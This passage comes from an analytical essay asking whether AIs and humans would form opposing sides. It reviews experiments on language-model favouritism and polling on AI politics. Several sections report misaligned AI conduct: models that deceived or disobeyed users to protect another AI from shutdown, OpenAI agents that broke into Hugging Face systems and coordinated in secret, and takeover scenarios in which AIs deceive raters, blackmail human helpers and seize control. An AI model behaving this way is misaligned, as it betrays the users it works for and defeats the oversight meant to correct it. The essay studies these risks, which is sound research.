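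The commenter also asked how far human groups would act as a cartel, refusing to sell their labour to AIs on the other side. Existing conflicts between countries make a complete cartel much less likely. North Korea has little reason to join one organised by the United States, and an AI that needs human help only has to find one government willing to provide it.

### What mixed sides would mean for safety

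If Hanson and Barnett are right, a sudden revolt by all AIs is unlikely. People could use some AIs to watch others without assuming that they were secretly on the same side, and a country attacked by one AI could hope for help from other AIs. A participant in the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* adds that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology. Someone who invents a gun isn't very powerful if other people can have guns too. An AI that could conquer today's world might fail in a world full of AIs with a stake in preventing it.

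Having humans and AIs on both sides would not make war less destructive. Barnett accepts that AI could make war more likely by speeding up the invention of powerful weapons. Kokotajlo notes that in a war between AIs, a side that didn't have to worry about killing or mistreating humans might gain an advantage. Mixed sides also would not protect people from a dictator with obedient AIs.

Humans could also lose out without a war. Nick K. thought that AIs might not form a united front, but that the other outcomes could look much the same to us. Hanson expects AIs' share of wealth to grow even if everyone obeys the law, and accepts that humans might no longer be central to running civilisation. This troubles him less than it troubles most people, because he regards AIs as a kind of descendant.

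Men and women have never fought a war as opposing sides, and family ties join them in almost every household. Yet until Parliament began to change the law in 1870, English common law gave a husband control over most of what his wife earned or owned. Humans could similarly have AI colleagues, business partners and friends, never face a united army of AIs, and still have little say over how they live.

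## Whether today's AI models favour AIs over humans

In the arguments for an alliance of AIs and for mixed sides, AIs choose allies for what they can offer, not out of liking. But AIs would find it easier to unite against people if they already treated other AIs better than humans, and harder if they treated humans better. Researchers have tested for such favouritism in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote. In these experiments, the models share out points, choose between texts or decide what happens to another AI in an invented scenario.

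### Favouritism that disappears when the others are human

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang and colleagues repeated Tajfel's minimal-group experiment with 64 AI agents running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. Each agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one table, column 7 gave both recipients 12 points, while column 1 gave the first recipient 18 and the second 6. When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group, so a low column number meant favouritism.

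The tables differed in how much an insider's gain cost the outsider. These are the average columns that agents chose when dividing points between an insider and an outsider:

| Other group | Costs outsider twice the gain | Costs outsider the same | Costs outsider half the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| Humans | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Humans, but agents led to doubt it | 6.02 | 2.88 | 2.22 |

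When both recipients came from the same group, the averages were between about 6.5 and 7.2, close to an even split. Agents facing another group of AIs therefore moved two to four columns towards their own group, out of a possible six or so. In the middle table, their average choice was close to column 4, which gives the insider 15 points and the outsider 9. When the other group was human, the agents showed no significant favouritism. The favouritism returned when Wang and colleagues led agents to doubt that the other group was really human, but the researchers did not test whether agents would develop this doubt on their own.

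Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only while it believes it is dealing with humans. The results fit this explanation, but the agents' profiles described them as middle-school pupils. In the version without humans, the model was therefore playing a schoolchild who favoured some schoolchildren over others, much as Tajfel's participants had. We don't know what it would have done without an assigned persona.

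The experiment also never put humans and AIs in the same group, so we can't tell whether the model would side with its own team or with other AIs if it had to choose.

### When giving has a price

The agents in that experiment could not keep any points for themselves. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether favouritism persists when they can, using 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Eight agents at a time belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, and each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version it had to give all ten away, and in the other it could keep some.

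Chen measured favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's. When agents could keep no points, the group names alone produced a median favouritism of about 6 points in the 12 OpenAI models that clearly reacted to them. When agents could keep points, the median fell to about 2. For GPT-4o mini, the model Wang and colleagues used, favouritism fell from 2.7 to 1.5. Two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no favouritism in either version.

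Experience affected favouritism more than group names did. After ten rounds in which agents could see who gave what to whom, favouritism in the costly version rose by a further 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Chen then replaced the real record of these rounds with invented ones. When the record showed everyone splitting evenly, favouritism almost vanished. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all 18 models favoured the other group too. When it showed each group favouring its own members, GPT-6 Astra, which had seemed indifferent to groups, favoured its own by 5.6 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so by only 0.8.

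An individual's past behaviour could also outweigh their group membership. When an insider had been stingy to the agent and an outsider generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, but the four smallest favoured the insider.

Chen concludes that the models copy the behaviour they have observed and have no fixed loyalty to a group. All the agents were AIs, so the experiment can't show whether models would learn to favour AIs over humans in the same way. If they did, an AI that mostly saw AIs helping one another at people's expense might join in, and one that had worked in loyal mixed teams might stay loyal to its team. The size of the effects in the experiment also depended on how the instructions were worded. A plainer version removed the effect of experience in several of the older models.

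### A taste for text written by AI

Models sometimes favour AIs over humans even when nobody mentions groups. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected descriptions that people had written of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models describe the same items. The models then chose between a person's description and a model's, without being told who had written each. For example, they chose which of two products to recommend when both descriptions were of the same product.

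To check whether the AI descriptions were simply better, Laurito and colleagues gave people the same choices for the texts written by two of the models.

| Item described | Author of the AI text | People who chose the AI text | Models that chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
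| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The percentages are shares of choices. The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers and absent for one set of film summaries. The human comparison is weak because it rests on 13 research assistants, with only six for each kind of item. Unlike real shoppers, they had no use for the products. All five models are old by late-2026 standards.

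If models preferred their own writing, that would support treating each model as its own in-group. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how attractive the text was to all the models and how much each model liked AI text in general. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true difference could be zero. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, did not favour each other's texts either. By comparison, the gap between models and people for GPT-4's product descriptions was 41 to 59 points, depending on the model choosing.

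Żatuchin also found that the order of the texts decided many of the choices. In the runs that recorded this, for a median of 40% of items, the models consistently picked the first text or consistently picked the second, regardless of who wrote it. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this order effect would tend to hide a preference for AI text rather than create one.

A preference shared by models from rival companies looks more like favouritism towards AIs in general than loyalty to their own lineage. But a human seller can benefit from it by asking a chatbot to write an advertisement. In the terms of Caselli and Coleman's model, passing as a member of the favoured group costs no more than a subscription, so the preference could not exclude humans for long. It would mainly divide people who use AI from people who can't or won't, which is one of the outcomes that worry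 Laurito and colleagues. They also consider a future in which AI agents trade for themselves, using technology that people can't buy. Passing would then be much harder, and humans might lose business as a group.

### Whether models protect other AIs

In 2026, a Berkeley team led by the computer scientist Dawn Song tested whether models would follow instructions that led to another AI being shut down. According to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes deceived or disobeyed their users to protect the other AI. They did so more for an AI that had cooperated with them, but some also protected uncooperative ones. Song told Fortune (2026) that the instructions never mentioned protecting anyone. The models learned about their relationship with the other AI from documents they found during the task.

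The team's possible explanations, according to Fortune, were that the models imitate how people protect one another, dislike harming other agents, or feel "something resembling AI solidarity". If solidarity were the cause, the models should do less for a human in the same position. Other researchers repeated part of the experiment with four models, replacing the AI facing shutdown with an employee facing dismissal, and the models protected the human about as much. This is some of the most direct evidence against a special loyalty to AIs, though the comparison isn't exact because dismissal is less final than deletion.

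A general dislike of harm doesn't fully explain the models' choices either. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), AI agents sharing a lake voted on rules that would remove one of them. Approval fell by only 10 percentage points when the voters were told that the removed agent would not survive, but by 28 points when due process was required. The agents' willingness to be removed themselves was 91% with one added sentence and 2.5% with another. If one sentence can change the results that much, a model's decision to spare another AI may be a poor guide to what it would decide in a differently worded case.

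*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cast 12 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, as androids and asked them to choose directly between an artificial being and a human. Every model sacrificed another android to save a human at least 94% of the time. But when the models had to shoot an android to obtain information needed to keep humans safe, seven of the 12 usually refused. GPT-4o mini always refused, and GPT-4.1 mini always fired.

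Li and colleagues argue that a model that was merely a tool would have shot the android, and that the models don't apply a consistent principle. But many people would also distinguish between choosing whom to rescue and shooting a bystander for information. To show that the models were protecting their own kind, the researchers would need a version with a human bystander. The scene comes from a video game, *Detroit: Become Human*, where it tests whether the android hero feels empathy. Models trained on text about the game might have learned which answer suited the character.

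### Where the preferences might come from

Human writing often praises "us" and criticises "them", and a model that learns to predict it may learn to do the same. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having them complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". Across the models that could simply continue a text, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In samples of human text from the web, the figures were 68% and 70%.

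Hu and colleagues then trained some smaller models on social media posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The figures for these models rose from 86% to 361% for positive sentences and from 83% to 550% for negative ones. When the researchers left out posts that praised the writer's side or attacked the other, one model ended up about as biased as before this training, or less. Models that developers had trained further to give answers people prefer also tended to be less biased. Developers can therefore strengthen or weaken these biases through their choice of training data, even unintentionally.

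Imitation explains why models favour whatever group they are told they belong to. It doesn't explain why they would favour AIs, since "we" in human writing nearly always refers to people. The main exception is fiction, where robots often band together against humans, and a model that matched its situation to such a story might act it out.

Familiarity is a better explanation for the product descriptions. Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Żatuchin, found that models give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. In another experiment Żatuchin describes, putting two answers into the same style reduced models' preference for their own by a third to a half. A preference for familiar prose could still put humans at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage would disappear if they changed their style. Such a preference can't explain favouritism in the points tasks, where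 the recipients had written nothing.

Developers also train models to be helpful and fair to people. This may be why GPT-4o mini stopped favouring its own group when the other group was human, and why models playing androids gave up an android to save a person. But such deference depends on the model recognising who is human, so an AI that passed as human would receive the same consideration, while a human mistaken for an AI might not. GPT-6 Astra also split points evenly among AIs, which deference to humans can't explain. A general habit of fairness seems a more likely explanation.

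Finally, a model may be playing the part that the instructions suggest. In Chen's experiment, the instructions for the free version included the sentence "you receive nothing either way." With that sentence, GPT-4.1 mini gave all ten points to one recipient in more than half of its answers. Without it, the share fell to a quarter, and when the model could keep points, it never did so. Chen thinks the free version prompts a model to act out its group membership. The minimal-group experiment is also in many psychology textbooks, so a model may have learned how participants are supposed to behave.

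These explanations can all be true of the same model. A model trained to be fair to people might still write partisan sentences about "we" and "they", prefer advertisements written by chatbots and, because it is playing a sympathetic character, refuse to shoot an android.

### Setting the team against the species

To find out which boundary matters more to a model, researchers would have to give it both humans and AIs as teammates and as opponents. Fraune and colleagues did this with people and robots, but no one seems to have published an equivalent experiment in which an AI model makes the choices. Suppose two models, X and Y, can give points to four recipients, one at a time.

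| Recipient | Points from X | Points from Y |
|---|---|---|
| AI teammate | 5 | 5 |
| Human teammate | 4 | 2 |
| AI opponent | 2 | 4 |
| Human opponent | 1 | 1 |

Both models favour AIs over humans and teammates over opponents. If all the teammates were AIs and all the opponents were human, an experiment would measure the same 4-point difference for both models. But X gives a human teammate twice as much as an AI opponent, while Y gives an AI opponent twice as much as a human teammate. In a war with humans and AIs on both sides, X would probably stay with its team, while Y might help the AIs on the other side.

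Researchers would need to tell the model that it was an AI, without asking it to play a schoolchild or an android, and make it give something up to award points. They could then change one thing at a time to separate the explanations. If the model was imitating people, it should mostly favour its teammates, as Fraune's participants did. If it deferred to humans, it should be generous to human opponents too. If it preferred a familiar style, rewriting all the recipients' messages in the same style should reduce the difference in how it treated humans and AIs. If it was playing a role, telling it to answer as a human should change which recipients it favoured.

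The AI recipients should also vary, because a model might favour copies of itself but treat an AI from another company no better than a stranger. Some teams should have a shared history, because Chen's results suggest that a model may behave very differently after ten rounds with its teammates than it does at first. Making some humans useful to the model and others useless would help show whether it excluded only the useless ones.

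### From points to alliances

Even a well-designed points task would be a poor guide to which side an AI would take in a conflict. An AI can't spend the points, no one can punish it for a bad choice, and the recipients can't betray it later. In a conflict, its choice of allies would depend partly on who was likely to win, whether its partners would keep their promises and what would happen to it afterwards. An AI that always divided points fairly might still abandon humans if it expected other AIs to win.

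Models' statements about their loyalty may also be misleading. In part of Chen's experiment, one group attacked another while a third stayed neutral. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra never said they would leave the group under attack, but all of them left when they could do so by giving up three of their ten points. With most models, nearly every agent also gave up points to leave when members of its own group had turned against it. Yet agents rarely moved to a richer group when they could do so without losing points, unless that group invited them. All the GPT-4o mini agents accepted such an invitation, while agents running on several stronger models almost never did. These decisions are more like real choices about alliances than dividing points is, though the agents still lost nothing outside the game.

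A small preference for AIs could matter when offers are close. In the earlier example with two AIs, A and B, and humanity, A got 45 from its alliance with B. If A valued any offer from another AI 10% more than the same offer from humans, humans would have to offer it more than 49.5 to win it over. That would leave the humans less than 0.5 if they and A could get only 50 together, but they could still keep about 20 if the total were 70.

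Small preferences can also add up long before any conflict. If companies used a few models to choose suppliers, grant loans and hire staff, millions of copies could make the same slightly biased choices, and their errors would not cancel out as those of many different people might. Over several years, this could leave humans with less money and property to bargain with. The experiment with product descriptions is better evidence about this kind of disadvantage than about war.

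At least one case comes from outside the laboratory. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 had set up a message board and helped one another without permission. Their cooperation could reflect a shared task, their shared origin at OpenAI or a preference for AIs. These explanations would be easier to tell apart if we knew whether the agents would have helped a human working on the same task, or an AI that OpenAI had sent to stop them.

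## How humans are divided over AI

Even if AIs united, a war between humans and AIs would also require humans to unite. Most people would have to put being human before their party, country or employer. By late 2026, politicians in several countries were warning that AI threatened humanity, and large majorities of Americans wanted tighter rules. But they disagreed about what to do, and often about which other people to blame.

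### A war predicted in 2005

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected the worst conflict over AI to be among humans. He made the case in a 2005 book, but the idea was public by August 1997, when *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised his interview with Wired. In *The Artilect War*, a short paper that condenses the book, de Garis predicts that technology will make it possible this century to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. He expects humans to then split into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects, partly out of something like religious awe. Terrans want to prevent this because artilects might exterminate humanity. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and Terrans treat them as Cosmists.

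The argument for war is that humans can't defeat artilects once they exist, so the Terrans must act beforehand. The Terrans decide that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking billions of lives. The Cosmists expect this and arm themselves, and the war kills billions because it is fought with late twenty-first-century weapons.

Such a war would be about AI, but humans would fight on both sides, because the Terrans aim to strike before any artilects exist. The Terrans would be killing other humans while claiming to defend the human species.

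This forecast looks better now than it did at the time. Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006) compared the book to the premise of a summer science fiction film. Twenty years later, members of the US Congress have proposed a ban on superintelligent machines. De Garis also predicted that the American and Chinese militaries would keep development going because neither could let the other get ahead, and many American politicians now oppose limits on AI for much the same reason. Joe Allen, an activist and former correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, uses de Garis's vocabulary in *Countdown to Gigadeath*, which warns that some people in both America and China would sacrifice humanity to create a digital god.

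De Garis predicted the camps less well. When he asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the danger, they usually split between 60/40 and 40/60, and he thought such an even split would make the conflict more bitter. But people who attend a talk on artilects aren't typical. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of the American voters surveyed opposed companies building superintelligent AI. De Garis also expected political parties to form around the question, which hasn't happened in the United States.

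Many of the people building advanced AI don't fit his scheme either. They may be motivated by money, science or their country's security, and some are frightened of what they are building. People with such motives can accept a compromise that a religious believer would reject.

Terrans also have better options than killing Cosmists, because training an advanced AI takes scarce chips and very large data centres, which a government can regulate or shut down. In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans seize a world government, which he thought likely to exist by mid-century. Without one, Terrans in one country could purge their own Cosmists and still face artilects built abroad. The arms race he describes would also divide the Cosmists, since American and Chinese officers might both want artilects, but for use against each other.

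He estimates the death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three of history's largest wars can suggest how deadly another might be, but they are not evidence that it will happen or that AI will cause it.

### People who want limits for humanity's sake

The nearest thing to a Terran movement in 2026 is a coalition that calls itself "pro-human". In March, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), Bannon joined progressives, labour unions and faith groups to announce a declaration of principles. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit advocacy group, drafted its preamble. FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* rejects a "race to replace" people and says that AI "should serve humanity, not the reverse". It also praises trustworthy, controllable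 AI tools, so the signatories could have controllable AIs on their side in a conflict.

In September, FLI brought Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders together on stage in Washington for a "Pro-Human Assembly". NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) lists religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots among the participants. Smaller groups are also mixed. At an event held by the Humans First movement, Spitfire News found three speakers with a background in left-wing organising, while Allen, who voted for Donald Trump, sat at the back. PauseAI US, which wants to stop AI "from destroying the world", invited volunteers from across the country to Washington in April to learn how to lobby Congress.

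These campaigners mostly blame people. Sanders says that the future of humanity can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and Bannon told the assembly that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". This makes political sense because, by Posner's reasoning, a politician gains little by appealing to voters as humans, but a few very rich humans make a useful opponent. The conflict these campaigners describe therefore has humans on both sides, with the AIs working for the owners.

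The AIs themselves do sometimes appear as a hostile group. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, including one that read "We should obey collective". A politician who wants voters to think of AIs as one side can make that case much better with agents that find and help one another than with a single faulty chatbot.

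### People who take an AI's side

Some people would welcome AIs as humanity's successors. De Garis sided with the Cosmists, although he was as torn as his audiences. Finney noted that his picture was close to that of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also imagined AIs leaving Earth for space. Hanson regards AIs as a kind of descendant. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued that people should prepare for AIs to succeed them instead of resisting it. Elon Musk says that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first. Few people seem to hold this view, but some of them have had far more influence over AI than an ordinary voter has.

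Barnett also declines to side with the human species, but for a different reason. He says he is much more loyal to the humans who exist now than to the species, which includes all their potential genetic descendants. One of his arguments for building AI sooner is that faster medical progress could save old people who would otherwise die, though he accepts that this has to be weighed against the risks. Someone loyal to the species might gladly wait fifty years to make AI safer, since the species would still exist, but by then nearly everyone who is now 70 would be dead.

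This shows that "humanity" can mean at least two groups with conflicting interests. Barnett would deny that he is siding with AIs against people, since he expects people alive today to benefit. A campaigner who thinks AI will kill everyone could share his loyalty to people alive today and still want to stop development, because the two disagree about the risks.

People can seek rights for AIs without opposing humans. Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights for AIs partly to keep peace between humans and AIs. Other campaigners care about the AIs' own welfare. The Texas businessman Michael Samadi and a chatbot called Maya founded the United Foundation of AI Rights, which has AI members. The group is too small to be much of a political force, but it is an example of a coalition that includes both humans and AIs.

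Other people are attached to one particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users felt they had lost a friend and campaigned under the slogan "keep4o". OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. Many of the campaigners disliked GPT-5, so their loyalty was to one model rather than to AIs in general. If a conflict broke out, such people might support whichever side promised to keep their companion running.

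In a March 2026 survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 5% of Americans had used AI for companionship and 15% for personal advice. The 5% represents about 13 million adults. Most of them would presumably not take an AI's side against other people, but one willing person would be enough to rent a server for an escaped AI.

### A bill that divides both parties

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency set safety rules, and people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

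*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of mental tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Many AI systems already outdo people at a wide range of tasks, so the magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise existing AI. The second covers AIs capable of disempowering humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This treats an attack on one country's government as an attack on humanity, which people elsewhere might not accept.

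Some supporters of Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence work for companies it would restrict. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman has helped fund Leading the Future, a political network with about $100 million in initial backing that seeks to shape AI regulation. So even people who work for the same developer are on different sides. Some people who want more regulation also disagree about a ban. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for more government oversight but don't necessarily want a permanent ban.

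The bill has little chance of passing soon. Trump resists tighter regulation, and the Republicans who controlled Congress when Sanders introduced it could not even agree on milder rules. Democrats are divided too. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reports that some of them dismissed Sanders's earlier proposal for a moratorium on data centres as "China First" and "idiocy". In November, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

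The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey of 1,330 citizens in early 2026, found that Republican and Democratic voters both favour more regulation of AI. Their answers differed much more when the question named politicians. The two groups also differ over how much it matters for the United States to lead in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

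| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 77% | 53% |
| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump (Annenberg) | 73% | 8% |
| It is extremely or very important for the US to lead in AI (Pew) | 34% | 54% |

Though large, the gap of 65 percentage points on Harris and Trump was the smallest for any of the eight issues Annenberg asked about. On immigration, inflation and the economy, it was 75 or 76 points. Neither party has clearly won the public's trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had the Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%.

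This may not last. If one party campaigned to limit AI, its opponents might come to oppose limits for that reason alone. People would then be divided over AI mainly by party, and an appeal to all humans would sound like an appeal to one party's supporters.

### What voters did in November

Local votes on data centres in November 2026 may look like a revolt against AI. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests. They passed 27 measures restricting or objecting to data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped to build them. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) found big majorities against building data centres in voters' own communities.

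But people can oppose a data centre without thinking of AI as an enemy. Many worried about electricity bills and water. In focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, some called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and others feared surveillance. These are complaints about a nearby building that uses a lot of power and provides few jobs, and people have made similar ones about warehouses. If voters also wanted to stop data centres in distant towns that welcomed the investment, that would be stronger evidence that they saw AI as an enemy. For this reason, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against treating the local votes as a national mandate.

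AI also had little effect on which candidates people chose. When Buchanan's firm asked voters what had driven their decision, AI came last, at 1%. That 1% could decide a close election only if most of those voters leaned the same way. Of two governors who had grown more sceptical of data centres, Greg Abbott lost in Texas and Josh Shapiro won in Pennsylvania. Leading the Future's affiliates gave money to candidates of both parties, which suggests that its backers didn't see either as the party of AI.

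In Quinnipiac's September poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because a voter can prefer such a candidate, all else being equal, but still vote on the cost of living when candidates also differ on that.

### The same warning in rival capitals

Politicians who agree that AI endangers humanity may still disagree about which humans to trust. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI at the September assembly, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology entirely. When Sanders introduced the bill, he compared such a treaty to Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. He sees the Chinese government as a possible partner against a danger to everyone, whereas Bannon treats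 it as an enemy that America must deal with before regulating its own AI.

Politicians elsewhere have used similar language about humanity. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September.

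The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

An American socialist, a British prime minister and a Chinese party journal have all described AI as a danger to humanity. This is some evidence that the idea can cross national borders, perhaps as a shared problem brought Sherif's groups of boys together. It is weaker evidence of an alliance, because a country whose AI lags behind, as China's does, would gain from a pause whether or not it cared about humanity. We would learn more if China let foreign inspectors into its data centres, or if the United States stopped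 a promising training run because China had agreed to do the same.

Many American officeholders still put the AI race first. NPR quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, as saying that a moratorium is impossible because China would overtake the United States, and Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an essay from Keep The Future Human by a supporter of strict limits, explains why this attitude is hard to escape. A race between countries can end when they reach an agreement, when one country stops the rest, when they destroy one another's ability to continue, or when several of them reach superintelligence. Each government fears that if it pauses, its rivals won't. If one country gets close to winning, the others have reason to attack before it wins. On this account, fear of AI could lead to war between humans long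 before any AI rebelled.

Some American companies and politicians disagree about using Chinese AI models. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that firms including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese models, which are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk. They wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them. They were sorting AIs by country and assuming that an American AI is safer for Americans than a Chinese one, so their plan would do little to reassure a politician who saw all AIs as a common enemy.

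Ordinary voters seem less committed to the race. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey by Change Research wanted stricter rules even if this might hand the lead to China. In the firm's 2025 survey, however, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. People would like both stricter rules and the lead, and giving up the lead in a poll has no consequences, so they might answer differently soon after a Chinese cyberattack.

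Older Americans care more than younger ones about national leadership in AI. Pew found that 56% of Americans aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30. If the younger group keep this view as they age, national rivalry may matter less to voters. But people may also come to care more about national power as they get older, and we can't tell which is true from a single survey.

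### An opinion or an identity

Many people want AI regulated without thinking of themselves as members of a pro-human side. People who did identify with such a side would be willing to give something up for it. For example, a Republican who feared AI might vote for a Democrat promising strict limits over a Republican promising none, and do so again at the next election. Pollsters could look for such voters by asking people to choose between hypothetical candidates whose party and AI policy varied independently. They could also borrow Posner's questions by asking whether people would mind if their child married someone who campaigned for AI rights.

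National loyalty needs a separate test, because a poll that asks only about "AI" can't distinguish loyalty to country from loyalty to species. Some respondents will picture a foreign system and others the chatbot on their phone. A pollster could instead ask Americans how far they would trust each of four equally competent candidates to run their local power grid: an American engineer, an American AI, a Chinese engineer and a Chinese AI. People who put their species first would trust the Chinese engineer more than the American AI, and people who put their country first would do the reverse.

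On the evidence so far, the slogan "humanity against AI" appeals to many people but has little effect on their behaviour. Most Americans also have a practical reason not to treat every AI as an enemy, because they use AI themselves. In Annenberg's survey, 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it, so at least 32% were in both groups.

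## Who is on each side in published risk scenarios

Several well-known accounts of AI risk put all of humanity on one side, though few people today act as members of such a side. The choice of who fights whom in a scenario can determine the outcome. For example, if every AI joins a revolt, humans have no AIs left to defend them. Some authors argue for the sides they choose, while others assume them to study something else, such as how strong the AIs would be or whether better laws could keep the peace.

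### All AIs against all humans

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked readers to suppose that AIs everywhere were working together to overthrow humanity. He argued that they could win even if each was only about as capable as a person. He estimated that whoever trained the first such AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, more than a thousand times Google's workforce. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware to run further copies.

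Karnofsky argues that AIs controlled by many different parties would not keep one another in check if they coordinated. But suppose AIs have twice the resources of humans and some AIs stay loyal. The rebels would then need three-quarters of all AI resources to match the humans and loyal AIs combined. If AIs and humans had equal resources, every AI would have to rebel to match the humans. Cortés won with far fewer resources than his opponents, but he had local allies.

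In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs also have human allies. They need servers that nobody will switch off, and they get them from people they deceive, blackmail, or promise to treat well after the takeover. The sides are therefore all AIs and some humans against the remaining humans, though any of the human helpers might go to the police.

In Ajeya Cotra's 2022 story, a company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, by rewarding it for work that people rate highly. Alex learns that deceiving the raters sometimes earns a better rating. Magma then runs many copies of Alex, which do research faster than people can follow. Eventually the copies can secure their rewards more reliably by taking control from the people who give them. Cotra argues at length that Alex would want to do this, but says much less about why the copies would act together.

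If each copy of Alex wants only its own reward, the copies have separate aims. They might still cooperate, since a reward is only a number in a computer's memory and giving every copy the highest score would take almost no resources. But each copy would have to trust the others to protect its score after the takeover, and Magma could offer a high score to any copy that reported the plot. An AI from another company would have no stake in Alex's scores, so if Magma had close rivals, Alex's copies might face equally capable opponents.

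### A war between two players

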